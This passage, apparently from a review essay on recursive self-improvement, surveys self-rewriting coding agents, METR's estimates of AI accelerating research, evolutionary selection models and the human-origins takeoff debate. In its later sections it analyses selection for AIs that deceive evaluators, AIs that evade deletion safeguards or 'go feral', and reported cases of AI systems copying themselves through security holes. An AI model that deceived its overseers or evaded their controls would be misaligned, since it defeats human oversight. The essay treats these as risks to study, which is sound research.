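If self-modification compounds, later rounds should gain more than earlier ones because the agent making the changes has become better at it. Three of the teams also ran a version that kept this agent fixed, with the original agent or meta agent making all the changes.

| Experiment | Gain with a fixed improver | Gain with a changing improver |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 19.0 points | 30.0 points |
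| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.0 points | 24.0 points |
| Hyperagents, reward design for robots | 15.3 points | 31.2 points |
| SelfSearch, SWE-bench Verified, GPT models | −0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| SelfSearch, SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek models | 2.1 points | 5.0 points |

The changing improver did better each time, although in SelfSearch by only two to four tasks out of 120. The improvers therefore got better at some point during these runs, but determining whether they kept getting better requires results from successive rounds.

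Ren and colleagues report such results for two runs on SWE-bench Pro. Percentages cannot exceed 100, which makes late gains look small, so the last column uses the odds of solving a task.

| Run | Accepted versions | Score | Factor by which the odds rose, per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, simple original agent | First | 60.0% to 81.7% | 3.0 |
| | Next four | 81.7% to 86.7% | 1.1 |
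| Claude Opus 5.5, established agent | First | 71.7% to 73.3% | 1.09 |
| | Next two | 73.3% to 80.0% | 1.21 |
| | Next three | 80.0% to 83.3% | 1.08 |

The first run made most of its total gain in a single step. The second run's three stages added one, four and two solved tasks out of 60, a rise and fall that chance could easily explain. These figures and the hyperagents' single extra point after 50 attempts suggest that k, the growth factor from the earlier model, was well below 1 in these experiments.

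Rising gains would not have proved that the improver was getting better. In the additive model behind the Mendel Gödel Machine, suppose a scaffold has 100 features, 20 of them are wrong, and each task needs five features to be right. The agent solves 33% of tasks. Repairing ten of the wrong features raises this to 59%, and repairing the other ten raises it to 100%. The second ten repairs add 41 percentage points and the first ten add 26, even though the improver hasn't changed. A convincing test would take improvers from several stages of a run, start them all from the same agent and compare what each achieves with the same budget. The hyperagent experiment came closest, but it compared only the original improver with evolved ones.

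One likely reason for the shrinking gains is how much of each system stays the same.

| System | What the agent can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and way of working | Model weights, diagnosis step, archive rules, choice of parents, tests |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure that proposes changes | Model weights, tasks, tests, choice of parents in the main experiments |
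| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Model weights, the three kinds of edit, search rules, tests |
| SelfSearch | Its whole code base | Model weights, the runtime that connects model and tools, spending limits, search instructions |
| Explore-then-Integrate | Its scaffold | Model weights, the two-stage procedure, validity checks |

The language model's weights are fixed in every case, and they limit what any scaffold can achieve. Much of the progress came from letting the model use abilities it already had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the Darwin Gödel Machine's original scaffold, but it did about three times as well once the scaffold improved. The original agent could edit a file only by replacing the whole file. SelfSearch started with the same crude editor, and its agents also invented line-by-line viewing and exact text replacement, which human designers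 of coding agents had already found useful. Removing such a handicap gives a large gain only once, so one would expect later gains to shrink. That pattern is weak evidence about a loop that also produces better models.

### Loops that train new models

Experiments that include training are rare outside the large companies because they are so expensive. Jiang (2026) ran a very small one in *DARWIN*. GPT-4o-mini edited the training code of small language models that learn to imitate Shakespeare, and a genetic algorithm kept the best 4 of 10 in each generation. The models were scored on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The best model in each of five generations scored 38.05, 38.29, 38.68, 37.70 and 38.57, against 38.50 for the unedited code. The abstract reports a 2.07% improvement, which is the fourth generation's result, but the series has no trend and Jiang concedes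 that there was no significant improvement. The small models also did none of the editing, so improving them would not have made GPT-4o-mini a better editor.

At a large AI company, the loop includes the staff, models, training methods and computing budget, nearly all of which can change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. According to *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026), most of the METR staff involved think that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They attribute perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but are much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself.

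These estimates allow a rough version of the test that Yudkowsky proposed for Intel. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast, so taking the AI tools away would slow Anthropic by about 40%. The figure is 18% with the lower estimate of the acceleration and 53% with the upper one. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, but that was the effect of a single program, and METR's estimate covers everything AI does at Anthropic.

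Anthropic has reported a different kind of measure, a fourfold gain in staff productivity from its model Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what this figure means. On a straightforward reading, the model helps the company as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast. Even if that were true, research progress would speed up by less than a factor of four, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

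A doubling of speed is large, but it could still be a one-time gain from a better tool. Zinner notes that Anthropic's own technical reports had suggested a single jump due to Mythos Preview. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This differs from the experiments with scaffolds, which makes sense if the frozen model limited them.

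Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company expects it may meet this threshold very soon, and she thinks it already has. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states that the company is "not there yet".

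Nobody has measured whether Cotra's condition holds. METR's estimate compares one recent period with an earlier one, so it gives the size of the speedup but not how the speedup changes from model to model. If each new model speeds up research by the same factor as the last, progress will stay at about twice its old rate. Progress will keep accelerating only if better models speed up research by more, and by enough to outweigh any increase in how hard the next improvement is to find.

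## What is being selected: programs, lineages or whole systems

The self-rewriting agents in the last section mostly competed on the scores of whole programs. Such a score doesn't show which part of a program produced it, or how good the program's descendants will be. Both gaps matter for forecasts, because selection improves whatever it acts on, and that may not be the ability to make further improvements. Biologists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups.

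### Which part earned the score

Suppose a new agent has a better search tool but a slightly worse prompt, and scores five points more than its parent. If the system keeps or discards agents whole, the worse prompt spreads along with the tool, as harmful mutations did in asexual yeast. *From Grind to Grasp* requires a test that replaces only the tool before the gain can be attributed to it. Ten changed parts need ten such tests. If the parts' effects depend on one another, a full answer could take 1,024 tests, one for each combination of old and new parts.

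Improvers raise the same problem, since a strong final agent may result from a better improver, a better starting point or a longer search. The test described earlier, which gives both improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, can separate these causes only if the budgets are in fact equal. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) says the budget has to include the resources used to find the new improver. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that running the same number of generations does not make the budgets equal, since some candidates take longer to run than others.

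The best program to use can also differ from the best one to learn from. *HELIX* (2026) describes a system that improves a language model together with its harness, or scaffold, and keeps a portfolio of harnesses. In one test, a single harness solved 52 of 100 tasks, while the portfolio's harnesses together solved 79. Part of that gap comes from making more attempts. But the additional solutions and the failures are useful data for training the next model, and a system that kept only the best harness would lose much of that data.

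### Genes, organisms and groups

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that the gene is the basic unit of selection, because sexual reproduction breaks up every organism's combination of genes but passes on the genes themselves intact. Lewontin held that selection can act at several levels at once, as with the gene variants in mice that are favored among sperm but also cause sterility. The biologist Paul Rainey, one of the researchers behind the experiment on evolvability in bacteria, takes a similar view. His *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes life as a nested hierarchy of genes within chromosomes, cells within organisms and, in some species, organisms within societies, with variation, reproduction and inheritance at each level.

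Selection among groups can even outweigh selection within them. Suppose two groups each have 100 animals, with 80 cooperators in the first and 20 in the second. Each animal leaves one offspring plus twice the share of cooperators in its group, but cooperators leave 0.2 fewer because they help others. The share of cooperators then falls from 80% to 78.7% in the first group and from 20% to 17.6% in the second. It still rises from 50% to 56.8% across both groups, because the more cooperative group leaves far more offspring. Unless the groups mix and form again, free riders eventually take over both.

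AI agents that work in teams could face the same conflict. An agent that spends time documenting its changes may score lower than its teammates while its team outperforms other teams. Whether such agents become more common depends on whether developers select individual agents or whole teams.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

An equation published by George Price in the early 1970s separates the effects of selection from everything else that changes a population. Let xₙ be the share of type n in the population, fₙ its fitness and zₙ any trait one wants to follow. Let z′ₙ be the average trait among the offspring of type n, which may differ from zₙ because of mutation. A bar marks the population average. Harris, whose model of self-designing AIs came up earlier, derives the equation as follows:

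1. Weighted by offspring, type n makes up a share sₙ = xₙfₙ / f̄ of the parents.
2. The average trait in the next generation is Σ sₙz′ₙ, so the change is Σ sₙz′ₙ − Σ xₙzₙ.
3. Adding and subtracting Σ sₙzₙ splits the change into Σ (sₙ − xₙ)zₙ and Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ).
4. The first sum is the covariance of f/f̄ and z, because the average of f/f̄ is 1.

The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ).

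The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if fitter types have more of the trait. The second is the change between parents and offspring. The equation also works with groups as the types. In the cooperator example, selection between groups adds 8.5 percentage points and changes within groups subtract 1.7, giving the total of 6.8.

Fisher's theorem follows if the trait is fitness itself. The covariance becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average:

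Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄ + Σ sₙ(f′ₙ − fₙ).

Without mutation, offspring have the same fitness as their parents and the second term is zero. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. For example, if half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2, the variance is 1 and the next generation's average is 2.5.

If 40% of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the less fit type, the first term is still 0.5, but the second is −0.6. Average fitness therefore falls to 1.9, even though selection is as strong as before.

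Selection without mutation can only spread the best type already present. Once every member of the population belongs to that type, the variance is zero and progress stops. Evolution therefore needs mutation to produce new designs, although most mutations reduce fitness and make the second term negative. Deliberate design differs from evolution mainly in this term. If an improver's changes help on average, the term is positive and fitness can rise even in a population with no variation.

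### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can also change which design wins. Harris illustrates this with a bell-shaped fitness peak in a space of d traits. In the long run, a population on the peak grows each generation by the factor

f_max · [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2).

Here f_max is the height of the peak, and ν is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the width of the peak.

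| Peak | Growth factor with 2 traits | Growth factor with 10 traits |
|---|---|---|
| Height 10, as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 1) | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| Height 5, ten times as wide (ν = 0.01) | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The population on the lower peak wins because most of its offspring land nearby, where fitness is still high, while most of the offspring from the taller peak land where fitness is low. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites virus experiments that confirmed it.

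An AI agent that scores well only because many settings are exactly right would have the same problem if its improver edited carelessly. A competent improver would leave those settings alone, so robustness to random changes should matter less as the improver gets better.

### A tree of programs

Harris models the evolution of AIs that redesign themselves as a tree with no upper limit on complexity, in which lineages branch but never return to an earlier program. He thinks small, reversible mutations are the wrong model because one terabyte of memory could hold any one of about 7 × 10^(2.4 trillion) programs, and a redesigned program may have little in common with its parent. The probability that a program designs a particular successor depends on the program's code. Humans don't control these probabilities, but they do control how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and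 this allocation is the program's fitness.

Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs only one successor, and each successor is less fit than its parent, fitness can fall toward zero forever because there is no fitter program to select. Harris notes that a temporary fall might also be necessary to reach a better design, as in crossing a fitness valley.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. Start with one copy of program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the size of its lineage after s generations. The exponent is the limit of

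Zₙ(s)^(1/s)

as s increases, if that limit exists. It is the lineage's average growth factor per generation. Suppose that program A has fitness 4 but all its later descendants have 1.1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its later descendants have 1.5. After five generations A's lineage is still larger, at 5.9 against 5.1. After six it is smaller, at 6.4 against 7.6, and it falls further behind from then on. A system that kept only the better program in the first generation would have discarded B.

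Harris works out the exponents for a tree in which every program has two equally likely children, one fitter and one less fit. The root has fitness 1. A child's fitness differs from its parent's by 1/2 in the first generation after the root, 1/4 in the second, and so on. In a program's name, 1 stands for a fitter child and 0 for a less fit one.

| Generation | Program | Fitness | Share of its generation | Lineage exponent |
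|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.75 | 37.5% | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.25 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 01 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 00 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 111 | 1.875 | 26.25% | 2 |
| 3 | 110 | 1.625 | 26.25% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 101 | 1.375 | 18.75% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.125 | 18.75% | 1.25 |
| 3 | The other four | 0.125 to 0.875 | 10% together | 1 or less |

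Siblings have equal shares because a program's share depends on its parent's fitness. Average fitness is 1 in the first generation, 1.25 in the second and 1.45 in the third, and it approaches 2. Only the descendants of programs whose exponent equals the root's keep a share of the population in the long run. The descendants of 111 eventually replace those of every other program in the third generation, including 110, which starts out just as common.

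The table also shows why an archive can help. Program 1 has lower fitness than its grandchild 110 but a higher exponent. A system that had lost 11 and 111 would do better to return to a stored copy of program 1 than to continue from 110.

### When fitness has to rise

Harris found that average fitness does reach the highest value the tree offers if fitness has an upper bound and the programs meet a condition he calls η-locking. Under this condition, every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself.

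Suppose the bound is 2 and η is 0.1. Programs that aren't locked lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked copies in every generation, so their numbers grow by a factor of at most 1.8. Locked copies with fitness 1.9 multiply by 1.9 and eventually outnumber them. The same argument works for any fitness closer to the bound, so average fitness rises to the bound.

A weaker condition is that every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run average growth factor stays above η times the bound, which is just 0.2 in this example, and fitness can keep fluctuating.

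The theorem does not predict how quickly fitness will rise, and the highest fitness in the tree may not be very high. Locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves, also take over almost the whole population. Fitness still rises if the remaining unlocked programs find something better, but most of the computing power goes to copies of existing designs. In practice, developers can preserve old versions without giving them most of the resources, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

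If fitness has no upper bound, locking no longer ensures that most programs are good. With η at 0.1, average fitness can rise without limit while almost 90% of the programs have a fitness of zero. A new program may be so successful that its offspring far outnumber all the older locked copies, even though most of them don't work.

### Selection for deceiving evaluators

Harris then applied the model to deception. He assumed that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and the extra credit it gains by deceiving human evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, both rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, total fitness approaches 13, which is possible only if both approach their maximum.

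This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If deception took computing power away from capability, or if evaluators learned to detect and punish it, the best total might involve little deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. AIs could still evolve ways to score well without doing the task properly, but selection would no longer favor deceiving people in particular.

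Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to human behavior, and they can't change how they design successors in response to what other AIs do. The tree also excludes recombination, merged code and the reuse of parts from earlier systems, all common in software. When lineages share improvements, a good idea can survive even if the lineage that found it dies out.

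### Judging agents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the predecessor of the Mendel Gödel Machine, first appeared in 2025 and selects lineages. It is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for a lineage. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a high-scoring coding agent may have worse descendants than a lower-scoring one.

Their system estimates how promising an agent is as a parent by pooling all test results in its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 5 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 2 and 3 of 10, while agent B solved 4 and its children solved 6 and 7. A scored higher than B, but A's clade solved only 33% of its tasks and B's solved 57%, so B is more likely to become a parent again. The choice is partly random, so agents with few test results still have a chance of being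 selected.

The researchers checked how well different estimates correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants. They left out the agent's own tests and the branch that contained its best descendant, so that the pooled estimate would not include the score being predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

| Estimate | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
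|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, as used by the Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Benchmark score, as used by the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled score of the clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Benchmark scores accounted for between 8% and 20% of the variation in the best descendant's score, while pooled scores accounted for 61% or 39%, depending on the benchmark. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. When all agents are weighted equally, the pooled score's lead nearly disappears on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41, but grows on Polyglot.

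A weak correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' scores doesn't prove that capable programming agents produce poor descendants. An agent that solves half of all tasks will often score between 35% and 65% on a sample of ten, and this noise alone weakens any prediction based on its own score. Pooling results helps partly because it uses more tests. The best of many descendants will also usually score higher than the best of a few, so the result depends partly on how often the system chose each agent as a parent.

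The researchers then compared the finished agents. All three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot | Processor hours (SWE-bench / Polyglot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | 25.4% | Failed to finish / 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 / 2,385 |
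| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 / 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The reduction in time is much larger, but it doesn't come only from the choice of parents. The system can also stop testing an agent that keeps failing, and it creates and tests agents in parallel. The later comparison by Ren and colleagues fits this reading, since the two systems reached similar scores but the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed much less time.

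A longer run with 8,000 tests raised the score on the full SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks the search had not used, taken from a related benchmark, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. A leading human-designed agent using the same language model scored 39.6% on those tasks. Selecting by descendants thus helped to produce a competitive scaffold, but the experiment doesn't show that the gains grew from round to round.

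Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with exact knowledge of each clade's potential could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. Exact knowledge would require running every possible future search, so a real system has to estimate a clade's potential from the descendants produced so far. This information arrives late, because a new agent has no descendants and an improvement whose benefits appear only after ten generations will look useless until then.

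### Bred or wild

Developers currently decide which AI systems to copy and improve, but in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would still make AIs selfish. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarize his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, AI systems vary, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones, so Lewontin's three principles for natural selection hold. The argument adds that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures and that altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as kinship or repeated exchange of favors. Hendrycks thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold between humans and much more capable AIs.

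Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's principles are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them without much resembling evolution in nature. Engineers can predict some effects of their changes and make large leaps. They also copy ideas from competitors, so lineages mix and selection among them has less effect. Boudry and Friederich add that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether the variation among AIs will come from copying errors or from deliberate changes.

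They prefer to compare the evolution of AI to domestication, as in dogs, where breeders did the selecting. An article from Human Progress notes that dogs that attack people are put down or kept from breeding, and that human control over reproduction distinguishes domestic animals from wild ones. Selection by developers and customers could likewise favor obedient AIs. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

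Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without such control. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich because they doubt that breeders would stay in control. Selecting cows for milk yield doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which could also help them deceive people or evade restrictions. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be absolute.

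Arithmetic supports the first part of this argument better than the conclusion. Suppose every unauthorized copy of an AI makes 100 more, and safeguards delete 99.9% of them. Each copy then leaves 0.1 survivors on average, and the lineage dies out. If a variant evades the safeguards slightly better, so that they delete only 99% of its copies, each copy leaves one survivor on average, ten times as many, and the variant's numbers hold steady. Selection for evasion is therefore strong, but imperfect safeguards can still prevent evolution as long as they keep the average number of survivors per copy below one for every variant that arises before the lineage dies out.

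Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a letter to the journal that the ecosystem scenario is further away than the three researchers suggest. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeding can also go wrong because developers can only test how a complex AI behaves, which may not reveal rare failures. A fault that appears once in a million uses has only a 1% chance of showing up in 10,000 tests. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security holes. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve by selection, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

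Both sides therefore agree that control over reproduction is decisive, and disagree mainly about how long that control will last. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for when a system is evolvable enough to require controls. Such criteria would also make the disagreement easier to settle.

The dispute is about which traits will spread, not how fast AI will improve. Müller and his coauthors expect AI to evolve much faster than living things because AIs can pass on what they learn and deliberately improve their designs. But in an ecosystem without human control, the AIs that spread best may not be the best at AI research. In the breeder scenario, developers can select directly for research ability, so fast self-improvement seems more likely.

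### New units within old ones

The unit of selection can change. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, an earlier paper by Rainey, is about transitions that create a new, higher-level unit of selection, such as the multicellular organism. In most known cases, the new unit formed when separate lineages joined. Rainey (2026) asks whether one can also start with something a lineage itself has produced.

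Transmissible cancers show that part of this is possible. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, certain tumor cells spread from one animal to another and have become separate lineages that keep evolving long after the original animal died. But they are still parasites and have not combined with their hosts into a new individual. That would require parents to pass on the combination to their offspring as a whole.

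Rainey considers three routes by which AI could become part of such a combination:

- AI systems that don't reproduce could become so important to human life that people's reproductive success depended on them. This would change how humans evolve but would not by itself create a new unit.
- AI systems could reproduce as separate lineages and form partnerships with humans, as different species do in symbiosis.
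- Parents could pass AI systems on to their children, for example if every child received one derived from those its parents had used. Selection could then act on the human and the AI together.

The parts of a new individual usually lose much of their independence, and the lineage that started the partnership doesn't necessarily end up controlling it. Complex cells arose when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could become similarly essential but subordinate, even though they created AI.

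He calls the analysis speculative, and there is little sign of such a transition so far. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that growing complexity and teams of cooperating AI agents resemble what happens in major transitions, but that complexity and cooperation also increase on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

Rainey's business example is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. Companies vary and compete, but they don't normally produce offspring that resemble them. If a company's knowledge, routines and decision rules were encoded in an AI system, someone could copy that system, recruit new staff and start a similar company. Selection would then act on combinations of people, AI systems and procedures, which is close to the loop that METR studied at Anthropic.

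Selection among AI companies would add little information, though, because there are few of them. If the better five of ten companies survived each round, the limit found by Hledík and colleagues would allow at most about ten bits per round, and a round could take years. Most of a company's progress would still have to come from the changes its people and AI systems make on purpose.

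## What human origins say about the speed of intelligence gains

The experiments described so far measured fairly narrow abilities, such as growing on citrate or fixing bugs. Human origins are the only known natural case of a large and rapid rise in general problem-solving ability, so people on every side of the debate about self-improving AI cite them. Nobody can rerun human evolution with one condition changed, so most of the disputes are about what caused the rise and whether AI development shares that cause.

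### Growing brains and growing cultures

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, or a few hundred thousand generations. Human brains are now about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) writes that evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. *Australopithecus* walked upright but had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. He thinks brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate over this period. The growth did not continue indefinitely, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have today. The brain's overall layout changed little, apart from a larger prefrontal cortex.

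Technology has advanced from the first farming villages to Moon landings in about 10,000 years, while human brains have stayed nearly the same. Yudkowsky mentions molecular evidence that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, but much of that change may involve traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?* and other posts from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky treats the growth of brains and of knowledge as weak self-improvement, because neither did much to change the process that produced it.

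### What brain growth implies about returns

Yudkowsky's main claim about the fossil record is that better brains did not become steeply harder to evolve. If they had, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the one before it. He admits that choosing other fossils could give different intervals, so he adds arguments that don't depend on that choice.

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If additional thinking were worth little, selection would favor using the saved energy elsewhere, and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so additional thinking must have been worth more than the energy it used. Better designs apparently made larger brains more valuable, much as efficient light bulbs can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

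Another argument comes from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a small share s takes over a population of N individuals with a probability of about 2s. When it does, the takeover lasts about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With N = 500,000 and a 3% advantage, the probability is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the probability is 0.6% and the time is 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen tenfold, a tenth as many mutations would have succeeded and each would have added a tenth as much, so progress would have been about a hundred times slower.

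Yudkowsky acknowledges a gap in this argument. Selection acts on fitness, and a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness, for instance if everyone prefers the slightly cleverer mate. Selection for intelligence also probably became stronger as hominids did more with their brains. He therefore thinks the returns to a given amount of selection may have been roughly constant, even if brain growth accelerated.

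He then asks what would happen if the mind being improved also did the improving. A simple model makes the question precise. Let c be the total amount of improvement work done so far, and let ability be cᵖ. Under steady natural selection, c grows at a constant rate. In a self-improving mind, it grows at a rate equal to the mind's current ability. If c starts at 1, the results after ten units of time are:

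| Returns (p) | Ability under steady outside selection | Ability of a self-improving mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 512 |
| 1 | 11 | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 14 | Infinite |

Fossils can provide evidence only about the middle column, and nobody can measure hominid intelligence well enough to tell 8.7 from 14. So the fossil record is fairly good evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but the speed of self-improvement depends on differences too small for it to reveal. The model also doesn't specify how long a unit of time is, and its infinite value holds only if rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short.

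Applying the hominid curve to AI requires assuming that evolution remained the same kind of improver throughout and that improvement gets harder no faster for engineers than it did for evolution. Yudkowsky defends the second assumption by noting that engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as freely rotating wheels. The AI evidence so far is mixed. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but gains shrank quickly for agents that rewrote only their scaffolds.

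Because brains grew only fourfold, he also inferred that intelligence can improve greatly without exponential growth in computing power, and that an AI could make large gains on existing computers. This conclusion has held up less well, since developers have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power to train their leading models. That doesn't show that the growth was necessary, but it means that much of the progress didn't come from better design.

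### Whether culture did the work

Robin Hanson gives sharing much more of the credit. A comment on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* recalls that he held that social skills were what separated humans from chimpanzees. The motion at that debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson reports in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward.

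Research on cultural evolution supports part of Hanson's view. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that human cleverness comes from sharing information in communities over many generations, not from innate brainpower. Henrich also thinks that brains and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years, rather than brains evolving first and culture taking over later (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023).

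If he is right, brain growth is harder to interpret. Larger brains may have been worth the extra energy they used because there was more to learn from other people. Their growth would then partly reflect the value of absorbing culture, and improving the design of an AI that already absorbed knowledge well would not necessarily bring the same gains.

The jump from chimpanzees to humans might also be impossible to repeat. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, compares it to the discovery of evolution by natural selection. Biologists can refine the theory, but they can go from no understanding of life's history to a basic one only once. If so, a smarter AI would have less to gain over humans than humans gained over chimpanzees.

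Yudkowsky takes the point about sharing seriously but doubts that humans have used up its benefits. He thinks that chimpanzees whose brains were connected so they could pass on skills directly would still not understand linear algebra in a million years, because culture needs a brain that can use it. Humans also share knowledge badly, since nobody can copy a trained scientist. Hanson's argument would be strongest if going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% of what one learns mattered more than going from 1% to 99%. But large gains still followed the printing press, which came long after speech and writing.

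The disagreement is partly about whether the unit that improved was the individual brain or a population together with its stored knowledge. Language models already get much of human culture from human writing, so they can't repeat the gain from acquiring it. Stored knowledge also mattered in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, where losing the archive of earlier agents did more harm than freezing the improver. But copying a trained model copies everything it has learned, which no human culture can do with a person, so AI may gain from a kind of sharing that humans have never had.

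### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Natural selection favored the ancestors of chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and skill at inventing technology or accumulating culture made little difference to either. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument. It implies that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at technology long before natural selection favored those changes.

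Suppose ten such changes would each double a species' technological ability, but each uses extra energy and doesn't benefit an ordinary chimpanzee. Selection will keep all ten from spreading for millions of years. If a new way of life then makes technology valuable, all ten can spread quickly and multiply ability about a thousandfold. An engineer who wanted technological ability from the start would have made each change as soon as they discovered it, so the same gain would have come in ten smaller steps.

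Christiano concluded that the human jump in intelligence is weak evidence about AI, because developers will aim to make AI useful throughout its development. He expected its usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, and predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that what evolution selected for doesn't explain why the resulting ability was so broad. Selection favored chipping stone tools and outwitting other people, yet it produced brains that could also do nuclear engineering. Since natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must produce very general ability. This is a fact about which minds are possible, so it holds whatever the improver is trying to achieve.

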